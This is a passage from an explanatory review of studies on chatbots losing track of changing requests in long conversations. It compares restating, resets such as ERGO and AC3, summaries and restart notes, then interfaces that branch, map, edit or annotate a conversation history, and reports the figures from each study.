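| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

To see how much of the loss restating makes up for, divide the points it regains by the points the model lost:

share recovered = (score with restating − score without) / (score with full request − score without)

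For GPT-4o with Recap, this is (76.6 − 59.1) / (93.0 − 59.1), or 52%, and for GPT-4o-mini it is 44%. Snowball recovers 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports a 15 to 20% benefit from Snowball, which fits GPT-4o but is too low for GPT-4o-mini.

Recap may do better partly because it gives the model an extra turn. Laban and colleagues call recap unrealistic because an application can't know which message will be the user's last. This problem matters less for a person, who can restate everything as soon as an answer looks wrong.

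GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got the same list of details in an empty chat, 14 points more than when the list came at the end of the old conversation. For GPT-4o-mini the difference was 18 points. Each model had the same details both times, so the earlier conversation, which restating leaves in the context, must have caused the difference.

### Restating a request that has changed

Tack and colleagues tested two ways to help GPT-5.5 on 100 database queries, in conversations where the user added details, revised them or switched tasks. One was to remind the model with every message to look back carefully over the conversation. The other was to give it the correct current request at every turn, including everything the user had revealed so far.

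The reminder and the correct request both helped, but the correct request helped more. When the user switched tasks, it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole request came in one message. With only the reminder, the model still has to work out what the user currently wants, which is often what it gets wrong after a switch.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users change their minds more often, replacing some requirements and withdrawing others before asking for the final answer. In the hardest conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 18.4% of 125 tasks, compared with 59.2% when it got the final request in one message.

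The researchers then tried several remedies with Qwen3.5-122B on conversations of medium difficulty. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

| What the model worked from | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| The final request in one message | 0.778 |
| The whole conversation | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary | 0.354 |
| A compacted conversation | 0.392 |
| Current requirements, as tracked by another model | 0.467 |
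| The exact current requirements, with the conversation still in the context | 0.549 |

Summarising and compaction made little difference. A summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement, or drop the old requirement but keep a plan that depended on it. The tracking model had to remove outdated requirements and any conclusions based on them. Even supplying the exact requirements recovered only 44% of the loss.

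When the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed, the model scored 0.734, close to its single-message score, so the number of messages wasn't the main problem.

Restating worked better in a separate test, where Qwen3.5-122B used live tools for tasks such as deliveries and travel. Without a restatement, its partial-credit score was 0.103 lower than when it got the final request directly. When the user restated the request at the end, that gap disappeared. The share of tasks it completed fully didn't change in either case.

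### Starting again from the user's messages

If the old conversation is part of the problem, removing the chatbot's replies should help more than restating. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested this on 48 sharded maths problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of them with its own replies in the context and 90% with only the user's messages. Mistral-7B, a small model, rose from 6% to 35%. With its own replies in the context, it tended to keep asking for more information after it had everything it needed. Llama 4 Scout rose from 85% to 96%, but that difference could be due to chance.

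Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the restart. Their system starts again when the model suddenly becomes less certain about which tokens to write. It measures this with entropy:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Here P(v) is the probability the model gives to a possible next token *v*. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, H is 0, and H is highest when all tokens are equally likely. ERGO averages H over a reply and compares it with the average for the previous reply. When the increase passes a threshold, ERGO does the following:

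1. The model rewrites the user's messages so far as one complete request.
2. A fresh copy of the model answers that request without seeing the old conversation.
3. The conversation continues from the new request and answer.

GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.8 over five sharded tasks with ERGO, 57.7 with Recap and 44.3 with neither. The ERGO average was close to the 73.8 the model scored when one message listed all the details.

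The reported resets are too few to explain this gain. GPT-4o-mini reset about once every 29 details, and a typical request had about six details, so it reset roughly once every five requests. Even if each reset had turned a complete failure into a perfect score, the average would have risen by only about 21 points, but Khalid and colleagues report a rise of 27.5. For GPT-4o, the limit is about 12 points and the reported rise is 24. The researchers took the comparison scores from the original study instead of rerunning those conversations, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gain.

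Their comparison of reset triggers is more informative. With Llama-3.1-8B, they tried resetting when entropy rose, after every five details, and at random. On software commands, entropy resets raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for regular resets and 4.5 for random ones, and used the fewest resets. On database queries, entropy resets raised accuracy by 40.0 points, compared with 26.1 for regular resets, but used more than twice as many resets. There were only 50 questions per task, so this is modest evidence that timing matters.

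### How AC3 rebuilds a conversation

AC3, the method that *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes, checks the chatbot's earlier work before deciding what to do with it. A second model, the analyser, works in three steps before the chatbot replies:

1. It reads the system instructions and the user's messages, but none of the chatbot's replies, and writes out the current request. Newer details replace older ones, exact figures stay exact, and the analyser may not add assumptions of its own.
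2. It compares this request with the whole conversation and lists what the chatbot got right and what conflicts with the request.
3. It changes the context. "Augment" adds the analysis to the end of the conversation. "Reset" replaces the conversation with the request, the work that passed the check and the user's latest message. "Rewrite" has a model compose a new context.

Reset and Rewrite act only if the analyser finds a problem. The default version, "Gated Reset", also leaves the first one or two user messages alone and resets at most three times per conversation.

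The table shows the percentage of sharded problems that GPT-5-mini solved with each method. Joining the user's messages means putting them all into one message in a new chat.

| Method | Maths | Python functions | Database queries | Software commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| Chatbot's replies removed | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |
| User's messages joined | 80.0 | 68.4 | 32.0 | 87.0 |
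| ERGO | 80.0 | 43.9 | 12.0 | 43.5–52.2 |
| AC3, Augment | 80.0 | 52.6 | 32.0 | 47.8 |
| AC3, Gated Reset | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |

These scores are weak evidence of how often the methods would help in ordinary use. The researchers picked problems that GPT-5-mini had failed in at least 60% of earlier runs, and some of those would have gone better on another attempt anyway. Each task had only 19 to 25 problems. The researchers also replayed saved conversations and had the model rewrite only the last reply, so they tested whether the methods could rescue a conversation that had already gone wrong. They didn't test how the user might have reacted to better replies earlier in the conversation.

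The maths gain may come from answers in the analyser's notes rather than from a cleaner context. In a larger test with three other models, 47% of the maths notes contained the answer. On the rest, AC3 scored 2.6 points lower than using the whole conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. In programming and database problems, the notes almost never contained the answer, and the gains remained.

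The researchers also tested Reset on complete sets of problems, not just hard ones. Accuracy on 100 programming problems was 92.0% with Reset, compared with 83.0% with the whole conversation. On 107 database problems, AC3 raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%. The model solved 94.4% when it got the original request in one message, so almost half of the loss remained even with AC3.

Joining the user's messages worked as well as Gated Reset on the selected maths problems and better on Python functions and software commands. Ordinary users can do this by hand, without a second model. But joining reached only 63.6% on the complete set of database problems. The messages came from a simulated user that sometimes distorted a detail when rewording it. People are also imprecise in chat, so rewriting old messages may work better than pasting them in unchanged.

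### The trouble with asking for a summary

Laban and colleagues advise anyone whose chat has gone wrong to ask the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and take the result to a new chat. Their evidence is that models do well when given all the details in one list. But the researchers made those lists themselves, whereas a user following this advice relies on a model that has already lost track of the conversation.

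AC3 tested something close to this by having a model summarise the conversation after every turn. It told the model to preserve the content but didn't ask it to look for errors. On the full set of database problems, accuracy was 53.3% in one run and 47.7% in another, no better than the 56.1% for the untouched conversation. On the programming problems, summaries scored 79% to 80%, compared with 83% for the whole conversation and 92% for Reset. None of 340 summaries pointed out an error by the chatbot, so even a faithful summary could pass on the conversation's mistakes.

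Waiting for the application to summarise isn't much help either. The researchers rebuilt MT-OSC, a published method that condenses a chat's history in the background. At its normal setting, it changed only 6 of 107 database conversations, because it starts only once a conversation is longer than most of these were. When they made it start sooner, accuracy dropped from 60.7% to 47.7%. Chats that go wrong in the first few messages do so well before they are long enough for the application to summarise them.

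The analyser had trouble too when the researchers let it read the chatbot's replies. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Augment.

| What the analyser read when writing out the request | Maths | Python functions | Database queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the user's side | 80 | 53 | 32 |
| The chatbot's replies as well | 40 | 11 | 8 |
| Everything, with both steps done at once | 55 | 21 | 4 |
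| No analyser | 60 | 16 | 4 |

In maths and programming, accuracy was lower with an analyser that read the chatbot's replies while writing out the request than with no analyser. Each result comes from a single run on about 20 problems, but the fall in maths was large, from 80% to 40%, or eight problems out of 20. Telling the analyser to note where each requirement came from and use only those from the user didn't solve the problem. In another small test, programming accuracy was 13% with that instruction and 40% when the replies were hidden from the analyser.

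In the study by Liu and colleagues, the Mediator recovered more than half of GPT-5.2's lost performance by following rules to ignore the chatbot's replies. Careful rules may therefore recover some of the lost performance, but a user can't work them out in the middle of a chat.

Summaries also did well in two studies described earlier, but neither relied on a model to decide what the user had asked for. Huang and colleagues summarised only the chatbot's replies. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* used software to calculate the facts in each summary, and describes this as an upper limit for such a memory, not a usable summariser.

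None of these studies tested the exact request that Laban and colleagues suggest. It may work better than asking for a general summary because it covers only what the user said, but a user who tries it should still compare the result with their own messages before moving it to a new chat. It is safer to copy only the user's messages into an empty chat and ask for the consolidated request there, because the model then has no earlier replies to mislead it. The user will have to fill in references such as "use the second one", which mean nothing without the reply they refer to.

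### A restart note

Suppose the clinic manager's chat about the booking system has reached 60 messages. The manager began with three requirements: PostgreSQL, no cloud services and a budget under 5,000 euros. Later, they raised the number of servers from one to two and cut appointments from 30 minutes to 20. The chatbot has written working table definitions for the database, but its backup script failed. The chatbot still plans for one server and suggests cloud backups, even though the manager has corrected both mistakes twice.

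This is a good time to restart. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing so when further corrections no longer change the interpretation behind the work. It advises putting settled requirements and open questions into one specification. The manager's note might read:

> We are building a booking system for a small clinic.
>
> Requirements: Use PostgreSQL, which our technician knows. No cloud services, because patient records must stay in the building. The budget is under 5,000 euros. There are two servers. Appointments last 20 minutes.
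>
> Finished: The table definitions below. Our technician ran them on Tuesday and could add, move and cancel an appointment. [Full text of the definitions]
>
> Tried without success: The backup script below stopped with the error "permission denied". [Full text of the script]
>
> Undecided: How to send text-message reminders.
>
> Next task: Write a script that copies the database from the first server to the second every night.

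The manager takes the latest version of each requirement from their own messages and includes reasons, so the chatbot can judge cases the manager hasn't thought of. The manager leaves out the old server count, the 30-minute appointments and the cloud suggestions. Writing "two servers, not one" would bring the old figure into a chat that wouldn't otherwise contain it.

Of the chatbot's output, the note keeps only what someone has checked or tried. It includes the table definitions word for word, because a description such as "tables for patients and appointments" wouldn't give the chatbot enough to build on. The technician also needs to look for traces of old decisions, such as a 30-minute limit in one of a table's rules, which a quick test can miss.

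If time is short, the requirements matter most. In one AC3 test, the chatbot solved 63% of the programming problems when given only the written-out request, and 53% when also given the analyser's comments on its earlier work. For the database problems, the figures were 40% and 32%. These were again single runs. No study has tested notes like the manager's with real users, so the evidence for them comes from these simulated conversations.

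### What a restart can lose

A restart works best when the user's messages contain everything the chatbot needs. If the next message is "Simplify the second table", the user has to notice that the new chat also needs the table, because a chatbot that has never received it may invent one.

Automatic restarts lose a lot of this material. AC3 applied Reset to passages from chatbot replies that it had tested one by one. Reset removed all seven of the harmful passages that could be checked, but it kept only 5 of 66 passages overall and none of the helpful ones. AC3's gains therefore come from writing out the request again rather than from carefully separating good replies from bad ones.

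This matters more when the chatbot has been using tools. In the phone-fault tests described earlier, the untouched conversation gave the best results for all three models:

| Model | Whole conversation | AC3, Gated Reset | AC3, Augment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 57.9% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.9% | 71.9% | 57.9% |

Each figure averages three runs of 19 cases. The gaps for Gated Reset are small enough to be chance, but the gaps for Augment are too large for that. AC3 may also have had little to fix. When one of the researchers read 11 failed conversations from a similar test with GPT-5-mini, only one seemed to have failed because of misleading earlier replies. Most of the others had run out of steps or never tried the right repair.

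When restarting a conversation, it is easy to leave out what has already been tried and failed. In a real conversation from WildChat, a user building a Java program reported that an error was still there. Without the earlier replies, GPT-5-mini suggested installing the same software again. With all of them, it still repeated some old advice. After an AC3 reset, it offered new steps, including changes to two settings files that the other two answers did not suggest. The researchers chose this conversation because it showed their method at its best, but leaving out failed attempts is a common mistake, and the "Tried without success" line in the manager's note is meant to prevent it.

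*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) compares restarting a conversation with repairing only the part that went wrong. Its repair method, Loci, starts when the user rejects an answer. Loci estimates how likely the user is to want each remaining option. It then calculates the chance that each earlier interpretation was wrong by adding up the probabilities of the options that interpretation ruled out. Suppose a user asked for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the chatbot recorded "before 6 p.m." If evening flights now have a total probability of 0.7, that record has a 0.7 chance of being wrong. Loci discards interpretations that are very likely wrong, asks the user about doubtful ones and keeps the rest.

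The researchers counted the extra questions, checks and wrong guesses it took to recover with each method. In most of the tests, the chatbot had to guess something the user had in mind by asking yes-or-no questions.

| Task | Restart | Check old answers, newest first | Loci |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing game, planted errors | 63.8 | 13.8 | 10.0 |
| Guessing one of 200 bird species, planted errors | 428.4 | 25.8 | 20.5 |
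| Guessing game, the model's own errors | 41.8 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Travel and restaurant requirements, planted errors | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Restarting was inefficient in the guessing games because the chatbot had to gather every fact again, one question at a time, and could misunderstand the answers again. A person with a restart note avoids most of this work. The travel and restaurant test is closer to that person's situation because the user could state a requirement, such as the price range, directly. In that test, restarting took fewer steps than checking old answers one by one.

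Loci also did better than asking the model to find its own mistakes. In the guessing game with natural errors, it needed 41% fewer steps than letting Llama-3.1-8B, the model that had made the errors, choose which interpretations to check. But Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want at the start and assumes that the user hasn't changed their mind, so it suits a flight search better than work on a draft essay.

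### Knowing when to restart

A chatbot's tone is a poor guide to whether it has lost track. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* found that in 100-turn conversations with the full history, the models' accuracy collapsed while their reasoning stayed fairly coherent. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same question several times, its explanations even became more alike. None of the tested warning signs reliably predicted the collapse across models. The study didn't test ERGO's entropy measure, which relies on token probabilities that chat products don't usually show users.

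The manager can instead ask a question they already know the answer to, such as the number of servers or the total budget, and a wrong answer is a clear reason to restart. Getting the right answer is weaker evidence that the conversation is still reliable, because GPT-5.5 made extra mistakes in the tests by Tack and colleagues even when every message stated the correct request.

Better training could make many of these restarts unnecessary. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to answer a request that arrives in pieces as they would answer the same request in one message. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. They were far smaller than the leading chatbots, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

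## Interfaces that branch, map or edit a conversation

A linear chat history creates much of the work of writing a restart note like the clinic manager's. Users can correct an earlier message only by adding another one. If they try two alternatives in the same chat, the rejected one stays in the model's context. The history also records only the order of the messages, so the transcript shows that the manager asked about the backup script after the table definitions, but not that the script depends on them or that the question in between was a detour.

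Researchers have built interfaces that remove one or more of these limits. Some change the text the model receives, while others change only what the user sees.

### One correction in four structures

Suppose the traveller asks for a week in Naples on 1,500 euros and gets an itinerary, then asks for a boat trip and gets a revised itinerary. The traveller's budget then drops to 900 euros. Each user message has 100 tokens and each reply has 400, as in the earlier example.

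In a list, each message follows the one before it, and the model reads them all. In a tree, a message can have several continuations, or branches, and the model reads only the path from the first message to the newest. In a graph, a message can also follow from several earlier ones, so the user can merge branches.

In *ChatGraPhT*, Kimm and Tan (2025) built a conversation tree first and then a graph. In the graph, a user's message can follow from any number of replies, even replies in separate conversations. When the user edits an earlier message, the system updates everything that follows from it. A tree could also update later messages this way, but most chat products don't.

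The fourth structure is an editable state, in which the user can change any part of the history or have a model rewrite it.

| Structure | How the traveller corrects the budget | What the model reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List | Adds "My budget is now 900 euros" | Both requests, both old itineraries and the correction (1,100 tokens) |
| Tree | Edits the first message, which starts a new branch | The edited message alone (100 tokens) |
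| Graph with automatic updates | Edits the first message in place | The edited message (100 tokens), then that message, the new itinerary and the boat request (600 tokens) |
| Editable state | Requests a budget of 900 euros throughout | The old history and the request (1,100 tokens) for the rewrite, and only the rewritten history after that |

The tree gives the model the cleanest context, but the request for a boat trip stays on the old branch, so the traveller has to repeat it. The graph keeps the request, but merging in the old branch later to recover a list of restaurants may also bring back the old budget. Editing an early message also loses the savings from caching for everything after it.

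Kimm and Tan were the only people who tried their system. One of them first asked how to improve their design practice, saw that the system had treated this as a general question, and edited it to mention reflective AI tools. They found that large graphs became unwieldy and that the diagram didn't clearly show the order they had written the messages in. An assistant that commented on the whole graph sometimes interrupted too often or made remarks that were too general. Kimm and Tan didn't test whether the chatbot's answers improved.

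### What the main products offer

ChatGPT and Claude already store each conversation as a tree, adding a branch when a user edits an earlier message. Gemini and DuckDuckGo's chatbot, Duck.ai, allow edits only to the latest message, according to Barry and Hines.

ChatGPT also has a more visible way to branch. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature* (2025) reported its release to all logged-in web users in September 2025, after years of requests. Users open the menu on a message and choose "Branch in new chat", which copies everything up to that message into a new chat and leaves the original unchanged. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match* found that the branch opened in a new browser tab, with a line marking where it began and a title starting with "Branch". The mobile app didn't support branching at the time.

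The branch button works well for trying an alternative, but it doesn't remove a mistake made before the branch. Every branch includes the first message, so the traveller has to edit that message to get rid of a budget stated there.

Some people who ask for branching don't know that ChatGPT has it. In *Branching conversations for long-term learning and projects*, on OpenAI's forum, Mohitupa proposed giving questions about a lesson their own branches so that they don't clutter the lesson. A reply pointed to ChatGPT's existing branch button. A similar reply in the *Feature request* thread on branching acknowledged that that thread's proposal, with nested side threads and a visual tree, goes well beyond what ChatGPT offers.

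Grouping chats is a separate feature. With Claude's projects, for example, users have less background to repeat, but correcting the budget in one chat doesn't change the messages in another.

### A map beside the chat

After their interviews with heavy users, Amin and colleagues built CanvasConvo, which shows each conversation both as an ordinary chat and as a map on a canvas. Each message on the canvas is a box with a line to the next. Users can branch from any message, and the branch gets its own area of the canvas with an automatic summary. They can also zoom between an outline and the full text, search, add notes, and use a timeline to jump to an earlier message.

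Twenty-four people used CanvasConvo for five days. They were required to do only one task, developing several versions of something like a study plan or a story idea, and the researchers encouraged them to create branches and look at the canvas. Otherwise, they used it for their own work.

Most participants kept writing in the chat and used the canvas to get an overview or return to something earlier. One put materials in one branch and the guest list and other logistics in another, and also resumed an idea they had abandoned. Another reused a prompt in separate branches to compare plans for an hour a day and 20 minutes a day.

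Other participants got little from the canvas. One never used it and kept scrolling through the chat "due to force of habits". Another found it confusing to switch between the two views. A third said of branches, "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know." In CanvasConvo, a branch copies the conversation up to the point where it starts and gets nothing from the other branches. The software did this correctly, but the screen didn't make it clear. Amin and colleagues suggest marking the history a branch has inherited.

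The usage logs also show that people relied on the chat, which accounted for 47.2% of recorded interactions, compared with 28.3% for the canvas and 11.4% for the sidebar. Participants created 79 branches, about three per person, though some were probably made for the compulsory task. Fifteen of the 79 were created from other branches. Participants opened branches 93 times, but this count may include opening a branch just after creating it, so it doesn't show how often people returned to one. Visits to the canvas lasted 34 minutes on average and visits to the chat 13, but the timer kept running when the window was in the background.

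The logs contain 1,225 messages in 165 conversations, or about seven per conversation, which is too few for most people to need a map. Some conversations were presumably much longer, but the published averages don't show whether the canvas was more useful in those.

In questionnaire responses, about 96% of participants said it was easy to return to earlier parts of a conversation, and 91% agreed that CanvasConvo helped them keep track of ideas. CanvasConvo averaged 78.9 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 with a usual benchmark of 68. The comparison with the benchmark is only rough because the researchers may have changed the questions or the scoring. Standard scoring gives each person a multiple of 2.5, but the reported scores range from 56.7 to 94.4, neither of which is.

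Participants didn't rate an ordinary chat on the same questions. Separate branches should keep rejected ideas out of the model's context, but nobody tested whether this improved the chatbot's replies. CanvasConvo also couldn't merge branches, so people who explored two options had to combine the results themselves.

### Rewriting the history

Barry and Hines let users change the history itself. Their prototype looks like an ordinary chat with an extra "Edit History" mode, which works as follows:

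1. The user describes a change, such as making a question about 2021 refer to 2022 and updating all the later replies.
2. A model, Gemini 2.5, receives the whole transcript and this request. It can change, delete or add messages from either side.
3. The rewritten transcript replaces the old one on the screen and in the context for later replies.

The 17 participants did three tasks, once in ordinary chat and once with Edit History. The tasks were to correct an earlier mistake, add a requirement to the whole conversation and remove a digression. In the first task, participants asked about the GDP of Ireland in 2021, then pretended to realise that they had meant Iceland and, later, 2022.

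Participants rated Edit History better on all five questions. They found the conversation cleaner, its current assumptions clearer and corrections easier to make. They were also more confident that the chatbot would follow the changes, and less inclined to start a new chat. These differences appeared whichever version people tried first, and 15 of the 17 said they would use the feature in a real product.

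The test favoured Edit History, though. In ordinary chat, participants were instructed to add corrections as new messages, which left the old answers in place, and one of the questions was whether the conversation was free of outdated information. The participants were mostly technology professionals, who may also be more comfortable with such editing than most users. The statistical tests treated each person's three tasks as separate observations, making 51 pairs from 17 people. Because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, the results look more certain than they are.

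The researchers also compared one pair of transcripts from each task:

| Task | Tokens in ordinary chat | Outdated tokens | Tokens after editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct a mistake | 422 | 236 | 169 |
| Add a requirement | 608 | 353 | 479 |
| Remove a digression | 712 | 655 | 66 |
| Average | 581 | 415 | 238 |

The average fell by 59%, but most of that came from one conversation that was almost entirely digression, and without it the average fell by 37%. All six transcripts are far too short for length alone to cause much trouble. The more relevant result is that 71% of the tokens in the ordinary chats were outdated, although the researchers chose tasks that would produce outdated text.

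The study didn't test whether later answers improved. Participants were more confident that the chatbot would follow their changes, but they didn't continue the conversations to check. The experiments on context pollution suggest that removing outdated text should help. But the model that rewrites the history also has to read all the old replies, and reading old replies made the analyser in the AC3 experiments much less reliable. The rewriting model could miss an old assumption or delete something useful, and some participants noticed that information was missing. Rewriting also gets slower as conversations grow, because the model rewrites the whole transcript for each edit.

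### A record that no longer shows what was said

After the edits to the GDP conversation, the transcript shows a user who asked about Iceland in 2022 from the start, and it contains replies that the chatbot didn't give at the time. This hardly matters for a quick question, but it could matter a lot if someone later needs to know why a company made a decision or whether a chatbot gave dangerous advice. Barry and Hines accept that editable histories may be unsuitable for legal work and audits. They also mention the risk that an attacker could try to rewrite or disguise earlier parts of a conversation.

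Several participants worried about losing the original text and being unable to compare it with the edited version. Some wanted the changes marked, and others wanted a version history. An application could meet both needs by keeping the original transcript for people and sending only the edited one to the model.

### Choosing what the model reads

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and Gutierrez, 2023) describes an early system that let users hide messages from the model, which is less drastic than rewriting them. Hidden messages turned grey but stayed on the screen, so users could see what the model would receive. Users could also add, edit, delete or move messages, and drag them into another conversation. They could have the model summarise several messages, then correct the summary themselves, with the originals still available behind it.

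The traveller could have used Memory Sandbox to hide the 1,500-euro budget and both old itineraries while keeping the boat request. The system ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers published it as a design to explore, without a user study.

*Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with a system called Contextify. Users can include, exclude or edit any message, or start a branch from it. A map beside the chat shows the branches and which messages are active. A branch inherits the main conversation up to its starting point, but nothing from other branches unless the user includes it. Contextify also suggests when to branch or return to the main conversation, but does neither without the user's approval.

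Six people tried it for 15 minutes on a product-design task and did a similar task in ChatGPT. They mainly valued being able to see the context. One said, "I can tell which information is inside the context window and which is not." Being able to change the context also mattered, but Li and colleagues conclude that seeing it contributed more to the sense of control.

The study did not measure reply quality. In the paper's made-up example of how the system should work, a job applicant excludes some old messages about coding, and the chatbot then stops suggesting Python for a product-planning role. Contextify shows users which messages the model receives but not which ones affect its reply.

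### Adding the user's own notes

*Contexty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for capturing information that would otherwise never reach the chat, such as why a user found a web page important. Users can capture part of the screen with a keyboard shortcut and attach a short note. The system also takes screenshots automatically while they work in other programs. A model sorts this material into groups of cards on a canvas, where the user can correct and move the cards. When the user asks the chatbot a question, the system adds the cards that seem relevant to it.

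Twelve people used Contexty for 30 minutes with the canvas and 30 minutes without it, on tasks such as planning a trip or looking for a research lab. The version without the canvas still had the notes and screenshots. Participants rated the canvas version higher on all six questions. Their average rating for awareness of where they were in the task was 5.67 out of 7 with the canvas and 4.33 without it, and for control it was 5.58 and 4.00. They also felt that the AI understood them better, but the study didn't test whether the canvas improved the AI's replies.

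A separate test did compare replies written with and without the participant's notes. In both versions, the system secretly wrote both replies to each question and, if they differed enough, asked the participant to pick one. This happened for about half the questions, and participants picked the reply that used their notes 78.1% of the time on average.

That is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that an interface can lead to replies people prefer. But the improvement came from adding relevant information, not from branching, mapping or removing old messages. For the other half of the questions, the notes made too little difference for a comparison. Participants sometimes preferred the answer without the notes because it offered ideas they hadn't considered. They also judged only which answer they liked better, so an answer that echoed their views might have had an advantage.

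### Tracking goals in an ordinary chat

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the linear chat and adds a second model to track the user's goals. This model picks out new questions, requests or suggestions from each user message, then combines them with earlier goals or replaces goals that have changed. After the chatbot replies, the tracker marks each goal as confirmed, contradicted or ignored. The user can click a mark to see the reason for it and the relevant words in the reply.

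Because the tracker works separately from the chatbot, it can improve replies only by helping the user notice a problem and write a better message.

Ten people used OnGoal and ten others used a version without the marks. Each had 15 minutes to produce an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as formal and informal language.

| Average | Plain chat | OnGoal |
| --- | --- | --- |
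| Seconds spent reading | 66.5 | 56.8 |
| Seconds spent checking one goal in the latest reply | 29.8 | 34.1 |
| Seconds spent checking one goal across the conversation | 19.7 | 24.4 |
| Effort of checking the conversation, out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Goals confirmed, out of 6 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Goals ignored, out of 6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Coscia and colleagues report that OnGoal users spent less time and effort. The evidence for less effort is fairly good, but the three times add up to almost the same total, 116 seconds for plain chat and 115 for OnGoal. OnGoal users read less and checked more, and they experimented more with how they worded their requests, especially when the tracker showed that the chatbot had missed something.

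OnGoal users were more likely to think that the chatbot had met their goals, even though the tracker counted about the same number of goals as met in both groups. Some changed their minds after reading the tracker's explanations, perhaps because they noticed something they had missed or because they trusted it too much. Users rated the accuracy of its assessments at only 2.9 out of 5, so its count of met goals is also weak evidence. One participant said they ended up "fighting the LLM for what I wanted".

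Conversations lasted only three to five turns on average, and the goals stayed fixed. The study therefore didn't test OnGoal in long chats with changing goals, where it might help most.

### How much work users take on

These interfaces give users extra tasks, such as deciding where to branch, which messages to hide and whether an automatic label is right. Contextify users estimated that a newcomer would need between 20 minutes and two hours to learn it. That could be worthwhile for a project lasting months, but starting a new chat is quicker for a single question. One heavy user whom Amin and colleagues interviewed already had a spatial layout in their code editor and didn't want to track a second one for the chatbot.

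Contexty's automatic screenshots saved people from recording everything themselves, but also filled the canvas with irrelevant cards. About half the participants reorganised their cards, while others mostly glanced at the arrangement the model had made. Questionnaire ratings of workload did not differ significantly with and without the canvas. Kim and colleagues suggest that sorting the cards may have replaced some of the effort of keeping track of the task mentally. However, with 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

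Models can take over some of the organising. One Contextify user said they often forgot to branch unless prompted. They welcomed suggestions while looking for ideas but didn't want new branches once they had chosen a direction. They also wanted options beyond accepting or rejecting a suggestion, such as putting it in another branch for later. Three of the six users were happy to leave most of the organising to the AI. Another worried that people who only click "accept" would stop thinking about the task and have an "empty head".
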